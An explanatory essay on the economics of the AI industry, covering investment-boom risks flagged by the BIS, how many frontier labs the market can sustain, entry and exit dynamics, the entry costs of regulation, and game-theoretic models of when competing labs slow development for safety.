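Commentators disagree about whether the AI market will support only a few firms. *AI boom*, an opinion piece in Mint, predicts that no more than two or three will succeed because of economies of scale and network effects. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman agrees that the companies' spending looks like a bid to win such a market, but he doubts that AI is one. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas someone can use Claude even if everyone else uses ChatGPT, and switching between them has so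 far been fairly easy.

If Furman is right, the race is less wasteful than the BIS estimates, because a lab that comes third still has customers for its capacity. Investors could still lose heavily, because they may be paying for a dominant position that no firm will get.

### From boom to bust

The BIS paper also studies when firms make investments and how they pay for them. Firms rush to commit money before they know how productive the technology will be, because they want a head start.

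Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will earn 180 if demand is strong or 40 if it is weak, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now brings an expected profit of 10. A firm with no rivals would do better to wait and build only if demand proved strong, for an expected profit of 40. But if waiting lets a rival take the best customers, so that a late data centre would earn only 110, the expected profit from waiting falls to 5. The firm therefore builds now, even though it has a 50% chance of losing 60.

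Early investment on this scale makes the whole industry dependent on strong demand. "The more capacity the sector builds, the higher the productivity bar it must clear," the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul wrote, as The Business Times reported. A larger boom is therefore more likely to disappoint, and the disappointment does more damage.

Debt adds to the damage because AI hardware is specialised. If disappointing demand cuts the value of each firm's chips from 100 to 70, a firm that owes 50 can keep using them, but one that owes 80 may have to sell. The most likely buyers are other AI firms with the same problem, so the chips might fetch only 45. When firms have borrowed more, more of them must sell at once and the price falls further.

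Firms have also bought stakes in their own customers. In September 2025, Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's chief financial officer acknowledged that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia", according to the Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic said Google would invest $40 billion in the lab to help it get enough computing power, according to The Economist.

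These circular deals can help a lab build sooner than its own revenue would allow, but if the lab fails, its supplier loses both a customer and an investment. The network analysis in *The AI investment race* finds that one firm's trouble could spread to others through such links, especially if a few firms are at the centre of the network. Outsiders can't easily judge the danger. According to Quartz (2026), the BIS says that companies often disclose little about the terms and that firms might pledge the same asset more than once.

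The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) gave stronger warnings about the AI boom as 2026 went on. In January, its bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) found that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", though it expected firms to rely more on debt. By the end of June, its annual report was comparing AI with earlier investment booms that ended in recessions and raising the possibility of "a protracted investment bust", according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). The five largest data-centre builders had by then committed more than they were earning, according to Shivam's *BIS flags AI spending boom as growing threat to global financial stability*. Wheeler's *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) warns that a bust wouldn't necessarily make the industry more competitive, since the strongest firms could buy up the rest.

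### The case that the spending is reasonable

Firms may be investing heavily simply because they expect a great deal of demand. Wachter and Wachter start from this idea and work out how productive AI would have to be to justify what the five companies are spending.

The estimate assumes that the companies' $155 billion of investment in 2022 just replaced capital that wore out. At 25 percent depreciation, that implies a capital stock of $620 billion. The companies' actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, enough to replace old equipment and raise the stock to about $1,670 billion, or 2.7 times its earlier level. In the model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so the companies are investing as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive.

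The required increase depends on how long the equipment lasts. Under the same formula, it would fall to 2.3 times with a six-year life and rise to 3.0 times with a three-year life.

This method shows what managers seem to believe, and Wachter and Wachter say that the belief could be wrong. They also acknowledge that a winner-take-all race could push investment above what any consistent set of expectations would support. As a check, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required increase is still large, from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

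Combining the two papers gives a rough idea of how much the race matters. If the companies are investing 1.5 times the efficient amount, only two-thirds of the $2,452 billion is a response to productivity, and the implied increase falls from 2.7 times to 1.9 times. If they are investing three times the efficient amount, it falls to 1.2 times. These figures are only indicative because the papers don't measure investment in exactly the same way. Expected demand and a wasteful race can both contribute to the boom, and spending data alone can't separate them.

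A later fall in spending wouldn't settle the question either, because spending can fall even if the original investment was justified. Wachter and Wachter consider two further possible jumps in productivity, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50 percent chance. If neither happens, the companies already have most of the capital they need, and yearly investment in the basic version of the model eventually settles at about $441 billion, less than half the estimate for 2027.

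Revenue is a better test, and so far it is well below what the investment will need. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School estimates that the US AI sector must bring in about $3.55 trillion a year by 2032 to earn a 10 percent return, according to The Indian Express' *AI's trillion-dollar bet*. The consultancy Bain concludes that productivity gains in existing markets won't be enough and that AI will have to create new ones. Neither finding rules out that the revenue will come, but the companies have to pay for the chips before they earn it.

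### Training models and serving customers

A lab can use capacity to serve its present customers or to train its next model. Extra serving capacity lets it sell more now and lowers the price that every lab receives. Dixit's model and Besanko and Doraszelski's model both deal with this kind of capacity. Extra training capacity takes no customers from rivals until a better model comes out. It changes the gap in capability between labs, and a rival that expects to fall behind may increase its own training or give up.

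*The Power Game* separates these uses in a model of two labs that choose how much to train in each period. The price of computing power depends on how much it is worth for serving households. That value is limited because households soon have most of the reliability they want, but businesses that give AI longer and longer tasks keep gaining from better models.

Small gains in accuracy matter more in long tasks because errors accumulate. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right already seems almost perfect to someone asking single questions, who will hardly notice an improvement to 99.9 percent. In a task of 100 steps where any error causes failure, the same improvement raises the chance of success from 37 percent to 90 percent.

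The consumer market can therefore look settled while labs still race to train the best model. Furman makes a similar point by comparing models to cars. If engineers raised a car's top speed from 300 miles an hour to 500, racing drivers would care but almost nobody else would. He expects the best models to matter for cybersecurity and some advanced research, while most users manage with much weaker ones. He thinks the group of customers who need the best models may shrink, whereas in *The Power Game* long tasks keep those models valuable.

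To some extent, labs can use the same chips for training models and serving customers. Training a large model requires many chips with very fast connections between them, while a lab can spread the work of serving customers over smaller sites. Where chips are interchangeable, a lab with too much serving capacity can use the surplus for training instead of starting a price war. This weakens its threat to flood the market, but a collapse in the price of AI services could also leave labs with more computing power for developing frontier models.

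## Who enters, who leaves, and how many firms remain?

Static race models usually take the number of rivals as given, even when they compare races of different sizes. In a dynamic model, the number of firms results from the firms' decisions, as when lab A built enough capacity to keep lab B out. A policy that changes the value of being in the market can therefore also change the number of firms in it.

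### What it takes to enter and to stay

A firm enters if being in the market is worth more than the entry cost, and it leaves if staying is worth less than the firm's scrap value.

Suppose a lab pays 50 to enter the market and gets a scrap value of 12 if it leaves. Labs keep entering as long as a place in it is worth more than 50, and each entry lowers that value for the others. If demand then turns out lower than expected and a place is worth only 30, new labs won't pay 50 to enter and existing labs are better off staying than leaving for 12, so the number of labs stays the same.

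The larger the sunk cost (here 50 − 12 = 38), the longer a market can hold more firms than would enter it today. Two markets with the same demand and costs may therefore have different numbers of labs for years, only because one of them once looked more promising.

### Waiting for a rival to quit

When a market has room for only one lab, two labs may each stay in it for months, hoping the other will quit. Economists call this a war of attrition.

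Suppose two labs each lose 1 a month while both stay, and the survivor's position will be worth 20. In one equilibrium, each lab quits at a rate of 5 percent a month. Staying another month then costs 1 and brings a 5 percent chance of gaining 20, so each lab is indifferent between staying and leaving. The contest lasts ten months on average, and the labs together lose about 20, as much as the survivor gains. In two other equilibria, one lab quits immediately because it expects the other never to give up. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur.

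*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) removes this ambiguity. In its model, each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's, and there is some chance that a firm's costs are low enough to make staying in the market forever its best choice, whatever its rival does.

That possibility undermines the equilibria in which one firm quits immediately. If lab B is supposed to leave at once but is still there a moment later, lab A must conclude that B's costs are low enough for it to stay forever. A should then quit unless its own costs are just as low. B can foresee this, so even a high-cost B would rather wait than leave at once. Fudenberg and Tirole show that only one equilibrium remains.

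Each firm in the model grows more pessimistic as time passes. Suppose lab A initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that lab B will never leave, and that half of the weaker types of rival would quit within a year. If B is still competing after a year, A's estimate rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 33 percent. If B is still competing when three-quarters of the weaker types would have quit, the estimate reaches 50 percent. Eventually, A's chance of winning is too small to justify its losses.

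Firms with lower costs therefore tend to survive. In *War of Attrition*, a laboratory experiment with 3,800 contests based on this model, the less efficient firm usually left first. However, an AI lab can also lower its costs by neglecting safety, which lets it afford to wait longer than an otherwise identical lab that doesn't.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more labs

The number of labs may not grow with the market when firms can raise quality through fixed spending, such as research or advertising. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In a larger market, better quality pays off across more sales, so firms spend more on it. The extra spending can absorb the revenue that would otherwise have supported more firms. Sutton called this kind of spending *endogenous sunk costs* because competition between the firms determines its size.

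A simple contest illustrates the argument. Customers spend a total of S a year, and each lab's share of that money is proportional to its research spending raised to the power r. If n identical labs each choose the best level of research, each keeps

(S/n) × [1 − r(n − 1)/n]

after paying for it. Each lab also has other fixed costs of 4 a year. The table shows how many labs can cover their costs.

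| Customers' total spending | Labs when r = 1 | Labs when r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 5 | 2 |
| **400** | 10 | 3 |
| **1,600** | 20 | 3 |
| **40,000** | 100 | 3 |

When r is 1, a lab that spends twice as much on research as a rival sells twice as much, and a larger market supports more labs. When r is 1.4, the lab that spends twice as much sells about 2.6 times as much. Four labs would then compete so hard that each spent more on research than it earned in revenue, however large the market was.

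Sutton's result concerns the leading firms. Many small developers might still serve customers who don't need the best quality, and their number could grow while two or three labs at the top kept most of the revenue.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a similar force in AI. It cites an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems roughly tripled each year over about 15 years. As costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, where a single firm can serve the market most cheaply. But better models also enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

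In the first column of the example, if fixed costs tripled every year while customers' spending only doubled, a market with ten labs would have room for five after three years. If both tripled, it would still have room for ten.

### From many small firms to a few large ones

*The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) studies how an industry reaches its final number of firms. Every firm starts small, with high production costs. At random times, a small firm discovers how to produce at scale, and its costs fall permanently. Firms can enter or leave at any time. Entry is free, but each active firm pays a fixed cost. The paper focuses on equilibria in which large firms never leave.

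A small firm may therefore operate at a loss for the chance to become large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small firms sell almost nothing and lose 1 a year, that each has a 10 percent chance per year of becoming large, and that the discount rate is 5 percent.

| Number of large firms | Yearly profit of each | Value of each if the number stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 120 |
| **2** | 2 | 40 |
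| **3** | 0.4 | 8 |

A small firm is willing to lose 1 a year for a 10 percent chance of becoming the second large firm, because that chance is worth 4 a year. The same chance of becoming the third is worth only 0.8, which is less than the loss. The industry therefore settles at two large firms, even though a third would be profitable if it reached that size.

As many small firms as possible enter before the second success. With more firms competing, the prize arrives sooner and each firm is less likely to win it, but trying remains worthwhile. If ten firms are competing when one of them achieves the second success, the other nine leave at once.

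This sudden *shakeout* occurs when small firms are far less efficient than large ones. If size makes no difference to costs, there is no shakeout, and the number of firms stays constant from the start. If small firms are only moderately less efficient, they earn something from current sales and may hold on in a war of attrition, so they leave gradually. In some industries in the model, entry peaks shortly before the shakeout, because a late entrant that succeeds won't have to wait long for its competitors to leave.

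Wars of attrition with several firms also occur in older industries. In *Estimating a War of Attrition*, Takahashi (2013) adapts Fudenberg and Tirole's model to more than two firms and uses it to study American cinemas facing declining demand.

### When support for small firms helps

The number of firms in the market can be too high or too low for society. A firm ignores the benefits to customers that it can't charge for, so too few firms may enter. It also ignores the profits it takes from rivals, so too many may enter. Firms in a war of attrition also stay too long because each hopes another will leave.

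These effects can cancel out, so Beraja and Buera find that a market that ends up with a few large firms doesn't necessarily need intervention. In some of their examples where two large firms remain in the long run, too many small firms enter early on and too few enter just before the market settles. A subsidy for every start-up would then add to the early excess.

Even when the industry does become too concentrated, Beraja and Buera find that the government can wait until it has settled before subsidising small firms, provided that firms enter mainly for the chance to become large. Small firms that expect this support will take it into account from the start. If small firms also compete for current sales, support has to begin earlier.

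Waiting works only if firms believe the government's promise. Suppose the government in the example above wants a third large firm. Once there are two, a subsidy of 0.2 a year is enough to make small firms stay and try to become the third. But with ten trying, a third large firm emerges after about a year, so becoming the second is worth only about 9.5 instead of 40. A 10 percent chance of becoming the second is then worth slightly less than the 1 a year it costs to try, so firms stop competing for second place.

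To keep firms from leaving, the government must promise a later subsidy of about 0.26. It could then pay just 0.2 and still get a third large firm, so it has a reason to break the promise. If firms expect this, the government must also pay them a small subsidy while there is only one large firm.

Waiting is also riskier if large firms can block their competitors. In an extension of the model, the first large firm can cheaply make small firms unprofitable, and the government must be ready to support the small firms as soon as that happens. A credible threat of support may be enough to deter the blocking. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI required investors in its October 2024 funding round not to invest in its rivals. Such a requirement can make entry harder.

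The OECD is more worried about delay, warning that early action may hamper innovation but late action can let concentration become entrenched. Part of the disagreement is over whether catching up gets harder as the leaders grow. In Beraja and Buera's main model, a small firm's chance of success never changes, and in one extension it can rise as more firms succeed. If that chance instead fell from 10 to 5 percent a year in the example, the subsidy needed to attract a third large firm would triple, from 0.2 to 0.6. If it fell to zero, no subsidy would produce another large firm.

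Beraja and Buera use data on venture-funded American firms to judge in which industries governments can wait before intervening. They divide the firms into 155 digital and AI industries and, within each, compare the size of a firm at the 90th percentile with that of a firm at the 10th. The ratio is about 40 in the median industry and reaches 120 in some, compared with 33 for American carmakers when the number of carmakers peaked. They conclude that governments can generally wait longer to intervene in digital and AI industries than they could with cars.

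That comparison is weak. The data give only a range for each AI firm's number of employees, and the top range runs from 251 to 10,000. For cars, Beraja and Buera measure size by units sold, and they acknowledge that their source omits many small manufacturers. The source lists about 55 firms at the peak, while another study found about 275. Including the missing firms would probably raise the ratio for cars and could reverse the comparison. Most of the AI firms in the data also aren't frontier developers, so the ratio gives little guidance about a market with a handful of labs.

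### What a cement regulation did to entry

Regulation can also affect the number of firms even when that isn't its purpose. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) studies how the 1990 Amendments to the US Clean Air Act affected cement producers. Cement is expensive to transport, so a few plants usually compete within each region.

The Amendments required existing plants to obtain operating permits and new plants to pass an additional environmental review. Industry sources estimated that the review added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a plant. The new emissions limits didn't take effect for years, so the cost of producing cement hardly changed.

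Using about twenty years of data, Ryan estimated what firms did in each state of the market, then inferred the costs that would make those choices sensible. He found that entry had become more expensive, while the other costs had stayed about the same. He then solved a model in the tradition of Ericson and Pakes with the old and new costs, and estimated that producers and customers together lost between about $810 million and $3.2 billion.

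The existing firms, however, gained because they faced fewer new competitors. A static analysis would include their compliance costs but not this benefit, so it would wrongly show that the regulation had hurt them. Ryan estimates that it would also understate the total loss by at least $300 million.

A rule that raises a firm's costs can still benefit it by keeping a rival out, as the first column of the contest table illustrates. Suppose four labs serve customers who together spend 100 a year, and a fifth is about to enter. With five labs, each would have 4 left after research, just enough to cover its other fixed costs. If a mandatory audit adds 1 a year to every lab's costs, the fifth could no longer cover its costs and stays out. The other four then each have 6.25 left after research and 5.25 after the audit, compared with 4 if there were no rule and the fifth had entered.

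An AI licence or audit could have the same effect, especially if its cost doesn't vary with a developer's size. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. A $10 million audit would have added about 8 percent to that. For a newcomer whose first model cost $5 million, the same audit would triple the cost. A rule that applied only to very expensive training runs would exempt that newcomer unless it later tried to reach the frontier.

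Delay is another entry cost. Developers stay on the frontier of price and performance so briefly that a four-month wait for a licence could use up most of the period in which a new model would earn the most.

Ryan's figures measure only the cost of the regulation and leave out the benefits of cleaner air, so they don't show that licensing AI would be a mistake. An audit of AI systems could prevent harms worth far more than the competition it discouraged. Having fewer labs could also make the race itself more or less dangerous. And where a newcomer already needs billions of dollars for chips, the cost of an audit might not affect its decision to enter.

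### How many developers are there?

The number of AI developers depends greatly on which ones are counted. According to the OECD, 47 developers offered language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, and the number of available models rose from 22 to 453. Eight of the 47 developers were on the frontier of price and performance. *The Warring States Period*, an essay by a technology investor, counts ten labs operating at large scale: five in the United States, four in China, and Mistral in France.

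So far, these counts don't show the concentration that Korinek and Vipra thought might come. The market was already changing quickly when they wrote. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place among labs on a leading ranking 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra still warned that AI could follow the path of earlier digital platforms, where many firms entered and lost money for years until a shakeout left one or a few in control.

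In Beraja and Buera's model, many small firms enter because they expect only a few to survive. A growing number of AI developers could therefore indicate either a market that will stay open or one approaching a shakeout.

The counts also give every developer equal weight. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products used OpenAI's models, together received 69 percent of spending on generative AI, according to figures cited by Korinek and Vipra. Dozens of new developers could enter such a market without taking much revenue from the leaders.

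### Leaving without closing down

AI developers can leave the frontier without selling up and disappearing, and some of the ways they do so strengthen a rival.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid the company $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy" and suggest that the rising cost of competitive models contributed to them. Such a deal removes an independent competitor but gives its researchers to a larger one, so the remaining rivals may be no better off.

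The prospect of a deal can also encourage entry. Suppose starting a lab costs 15 and brings a 10 percent chance of a business worth 100. If failure leaves nothing, the lab is worth only 10 on average and nobody starts it. If a larger company would pay 8 for a failed lab's team and technology, the average rises to 17.2 and the lab is worth starting. *The Warring States Period* gives this as one reason investors still fund new labs, since their contracts can entitle them to be repaid first if the lab is sold. A competition authority that blocked every such deal would keep talent from moving to the largest companies, but it might also reduce the number of new labs.

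Mergers can reduce the number of developers without removing any capacity. Google combined its AI laboratory Google Brain with DeepMind, and xAI later became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

A lab can also retreat for a while and return. According to the same essay, SpaceX had spare computing power when its earlier Grok models fell behind, and it rented some to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and some to Alphabet for $920 million a month. It then returned to the competition with Grok 4.5. If these figures are right, the two contracts bring in about $26 billion a year.

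Rent on that scale can give a developer a reason to leave the frontier, because using its capacity to compete means giving up the rent. Fudenberg and Tirole include such opportunity costs among the reasons to exit. But the income also helps to pay for another attempt at the frontier, so renting capacity to rivals today can make it easier to compete with them later.

A lab with a rich parent company can survive losses that would close an independent lab. Alphabet and Meta can use money from their other businesses to fund repeated attempts at a competitive model. A model may also be valuable to the parent even if it earns nothing directly. Korinek and Vipra note that Meta could give its Llama models away because it makes its money from advertising and the models helped people create content for its platforms.

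In a war of attrition, such a company resembles the rival that will never quit, which makes waiting less attractive for an independent lab. But a company with enough money to stay may still leave if its shareholders prefer to put the money elsewhere. If investors stop lending to an independent lab or buying its shares, as they might in the kind of bust the BIS describes, the lab may have to leave even though its expected profits would justify staying.

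## When do profit-seeking firms slow down for safety?

A lab whose prospects worsen can leave the market, but a lab that fears a disaster may prefer to stay and slow down. Slowing down alone seems to help only its rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about their own profits would slow down anyway, without a government forcing them to.

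### A race against a safety threshold

Each lab chooses a development speed between zero (pausing) and one (full speed) and can change it at any moment. Its capability, A, is the sum of its past development. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than full speed. Neither lab is in danger while the more capable lab is at or below the threshold. When that lab is above it, both labs face a hazard of disaster, which may jump at the threshold and may grow with the distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both labs' profits.

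Until then, lab i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where j is its rival. A lab's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Because α is larger than β, both labs earn more when both advance equally.

This section's example uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of r = 3, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. To keep the arithmetic simple, the hazard is the same however far the frontier is above the threshold. If a period lasts ten years, a lab developing at full speed raises its own profit by about 20 percent a year and cuts its rival's by about 10 percent. The labs discount the future at 30 percent a year, and safety advances half as fast as a lab at full speed.

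### Racing, pacing and waiting for a rival

Most of the analysis concerns two pairs of Markov strategies. In the *racing profile*, both labs develop at full speed in every state.

In the *pacing profile*, a lab that is behind always races to catch up. A leader may race up to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pause until safety or its rival catches up. If it chooses to wait for its rival exactly at the threshold, it advances at the same rate as safety. Tied labs race when they are below the threshold, move with it once they reach it, pause if they are slightly above it, and race if they are too far above it.

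Suppose both labs are on the threshold. If they pace forever, each lab's profit grows at a rate of g(α − β) = 0.5 per period, so its future profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 periods, or four years, of profit at the current rate. If they race forever, profit grows at a rate of 1 per period but a disaster may end profits altogether, so future profits are worth 1/(3 − 1 + hazard).

| Hazard per period | Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Is the racing profile an equilibrium? | Is the pacing profile an equilibrium? |
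|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 3% | 0.400 | 0.435 | yes | no |
| **0.9** | 9% | 0.400 | 0.345 | yes | yes |
| **1.2** | 12% | 0.400 | 0.313 | no | yes |

### Why there are two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh's Theorem 1 divides hazards into three ranges, with cutoffs at (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In the example, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

At the lower cutoff, labs do equally well racing together and pacing together. When both labs slow from full speed to the speed of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and escapes the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than the growth they give up, they are better off racing. In that case, no Markov-perfect equilibrium (MPE) has tied labs pacing forever along the threshold, because either lab could do better by racing. A lab that races alone sets the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as if both raced and earns at least as much.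 At a hazard of 0.3, it can therefore guarantee itself 0.435 whatever its rival does, which is more than the 0.4 it would earn if both paced.

The upper cutoff applies to a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α, a larger sacrifice because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. If the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader gains by staying on the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows down, so the racing profile isn't an equilibrium.

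Between the cutoffs, a lab gains from slowing down only if its rival slows down too. Both labs racing and both labs slowing down are therefore equilibria. At a hazard of 0.9, both labs would prefer the equilibrium in which they slow down, but neither can bring it about alone. If two labs are level and one keeps racing, the other doesn't reduce the danger by slowing down.

At high hazards, the theorem rules out an MPE in which labs race in every state, but not every MPE in which they race in some states. At low hazards, racing is good only for the labs. A hazard of 3 percent a year means a 26 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and the labs accept it because they count only their own lost profits. If a disaster also cost each lab 2.7 years' profit at the rate it was then earning, for example through harm to its owners' other businesses, racing would be worth no more than pacing. Fudenberg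 and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they cared about harm to society.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a repeated game. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52 percent, and for both to be safe when it is above 92 percent. Between those levels, both outcomes are equilibria.

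### How large a lead will the leader give up?

Suppose lab A is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, equal to a year of full-speed development, and the hazard is 0.9. If A waits, moving at the speed of safety while B races, B catches up in two years. If both labs then move at the speed of safety, waiting is worth 0.370 to A, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. If B would instead keep racing after it caught up, waiting would be worth only 0.340, because A would have given up its lead in exchange for two years of safety. A's decision therefore depends on what it expects B to do after catching up.

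Whether A waits also depends on the size of its lead. At a hazard of 0.6, just above the lower cutoff, A waits only if its lead is less than about five months of full-speed development. At 0.9, the limit is about three years, and at 1.2, A waits whatever its lead. In the middle range, a close race is therefore easier to slow than one with a dominant leader, and a follower that races can make the leader more willing to wait by narrowing the gap.

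If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, a leader already above the threshold may keep racing briefly before it waits. Its rival is racing too, so the lead doesn't grow, but the leader keeps it a little longer by accepting some extra risk.

Pausing is less attractive when safety is far behind, because the danger comes from capabilities that already exist and so continues during the pause. In the example, it doesn't fall until safety has caught up completely. At a hazard of 0.9, two tied labs pause only if they are less than about seven and a half months of full-speed development above the threshold, which means a pause of up to 15 months. If they are further above it, they race, even though they would have paced forever had they started on the threshold. At a hazard of 1.2, they would accept a pause of up to 22 months.

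### Faster safety and more patient labs

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the labs give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and from 1 to 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, where racing was the only equilibrium, pacing becomes an equilibrium too. At a hazard of 0.9, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing labs pull ahead of the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that the gain from pacing outweighs this effect, but the racing equilibrium can persist even if safety advances almost as fast as the labs can. With the example's values for α, β and r, it persists if each further year of development above the threshold adds at most about 4 percentage points to the annual hazard.

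Patience matters only if the hazard changes over time, because the cutoffs for a constant hazard don't depend on the discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh convert a changing hazard into an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 3.2 percentage points with each year of racing, the effective hazard is 9 percent for labs that discount at 30 percent a year, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. For labs that discount at 20 percent, it is about 11 percent, above the upper cutoff, because they give more weight to the dangerous later years. Investors who demand quick returns could therefore push labs towards racing.

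### What promises and threats add

In the repeated game of racing and pacing, labs could sustain restraint only by punishing past breaches, but here Markov strategies are enough. Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame-perfect equilibria (SPEs), in which labs can respond to the whole history. For example, labs can use the same rule as in the repeated game and pace until either lab stops pacing, then race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is credible, but it sustains permanent pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing, the same condition as before. It does so at a hazard of 0.9 but not at 0.3.

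The result about threats also applies to other profit functions. With these, labs can sustain permanent pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every capability they will later reach. If they foresee a point at which a lead will become so valuable that racing is better, they can't sustain permanent pacing even today.

With more elaborate promises, both labs can earn more than they do by pacing, but they take more risk. In the example, if both labs advance by one unit, each earns 2.7 times its original profit. If only one advances, it earns 7.4 times its original profit and the other earns 0.37 times, an average of 3.9. Patient labs may therefore do best by taking turns developing beyond the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that an SPE can be more profitable than pacing for both labs when the hazard is in the middle range and r plus the hazard is less than α. The labs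 in the example are too impatient for this, since r alone is 3.

At low hazards, racing forever can be the only subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) outcome for labs that start tied at the threshold, but the proof requires the labs to discount the future heavily. At a hazard of 0.3, the example's discount rate would have to be above 4.7 instead of 3.

Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date that holds in every SPE. If a lab pauses and leaves its rival in front, the rival then has its own reason to avoid a disaster, and its caution protects both labs. This guarantees each lab a minimum payoff, so no equilibrium can be so dangerous that the labs would get less than that. The bound applies when r is greater than α and safety advances at more than half of full speed, conditions that the example narrowly fails to meet.

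All these results assume that each lab sees its rival's progress at once. A delay makes pacing harder to sustain in the middle range.

### Why a larger disaster may not deter anyone

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In his model, two players, such as the United States and China, decide when to deploy AGI. A successful system is worth V, and deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability p, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it isn't safe, each player loses K. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

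Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)K − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)K

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − p)K, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better when V is above I/[(1 − 2S)p], however large K is.

Suppose p is 0.8, I is 8 and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. Each player prefers leading to following once V reaches 10. If a disaster would cost each of them 40, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 20. Tan calls the range between 10 and 20 the *suicide region*. At V = 15, the leader expects to lose 4, but it deploys because a follower would expect to lose 8. If the disaster would cost 400, the region runs from 10 to 110.

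When K is 40, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 30. Even a player that ignored its rival and waited for a positive expected payoff would therefore deploy earlier than is best for society.

The problem gets worse if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose each believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Each then believes that leading reduces the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 4 when K is 40. The lowest value at which a player deploys falls from 10 to 5. If K is 80, a player would deploy a system of any value just to keep its rival from going first, so a larger disaster makes the race faster in this case.

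Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, wouldn't slow the race on its own. That follows if the accident changes only the players' beliefs about how bad a disaster would be. But it might also convince them that a disaster is more likely, which would make the prize less worth racing for. If p, the probability that the prize materialises, fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the value at which they deploy would double from 10 to 20.

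Tan proposes two remedies that break the symmetry. A liability that only the leader pays can raise the deployment threshold to the planner's level if it equals 2K, or 80 in the example. Tan suggests that the leader post the money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification. His formula assumes the leader pays only when the system proves unsafe, so it matches the proposal only if certification is accurate. He concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe and recommends the rule mainly for lesser disasters.

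The other remedy is to share the prize, as in the windfall pledges that Bova and colleagues study. In the example, the follower would need a third of the prize when K is 40 and nearly half when K is 400.

### What happens if a lab holds back?

Disaster also hurts both sides in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but there danger can lead to restraint because holding back makes disaster less likely. A leader that stays on the threshold removes the danger for as long as its rival is behind, and the rival may then join it in pacing. In Tan's comparison, a player that doesn't deploy becomes a follower while its rival deploys an equally unsafe system, so holding back leaves the chance of disaster unchanged.

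Changing this assumption in Tan's example changes the answer. Suppose that each player can wait, that nothing happens if both do, and that each is equally likely to be first if both deploy. At V = 15, a player's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival waits, K = 40 | Rival deploys, K = 40 | Rival waits, K = 400 | Rival deploys, K = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player waits** | 0 | −8 | 0 | −80 |
| **Player deploys** | −4 | −6 | −76 | −78 |

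A player gains 2 by deploying if its rival also deploys, regardless of the disaster's size, K (Tan's cancellation). Deploying while the rival waits lowers the player's payoff by 4 when K is 40 and by 76 when K is 400. A larger disaster therefore gives each player a stronger reason to wait, provided it expects the other to wait too.

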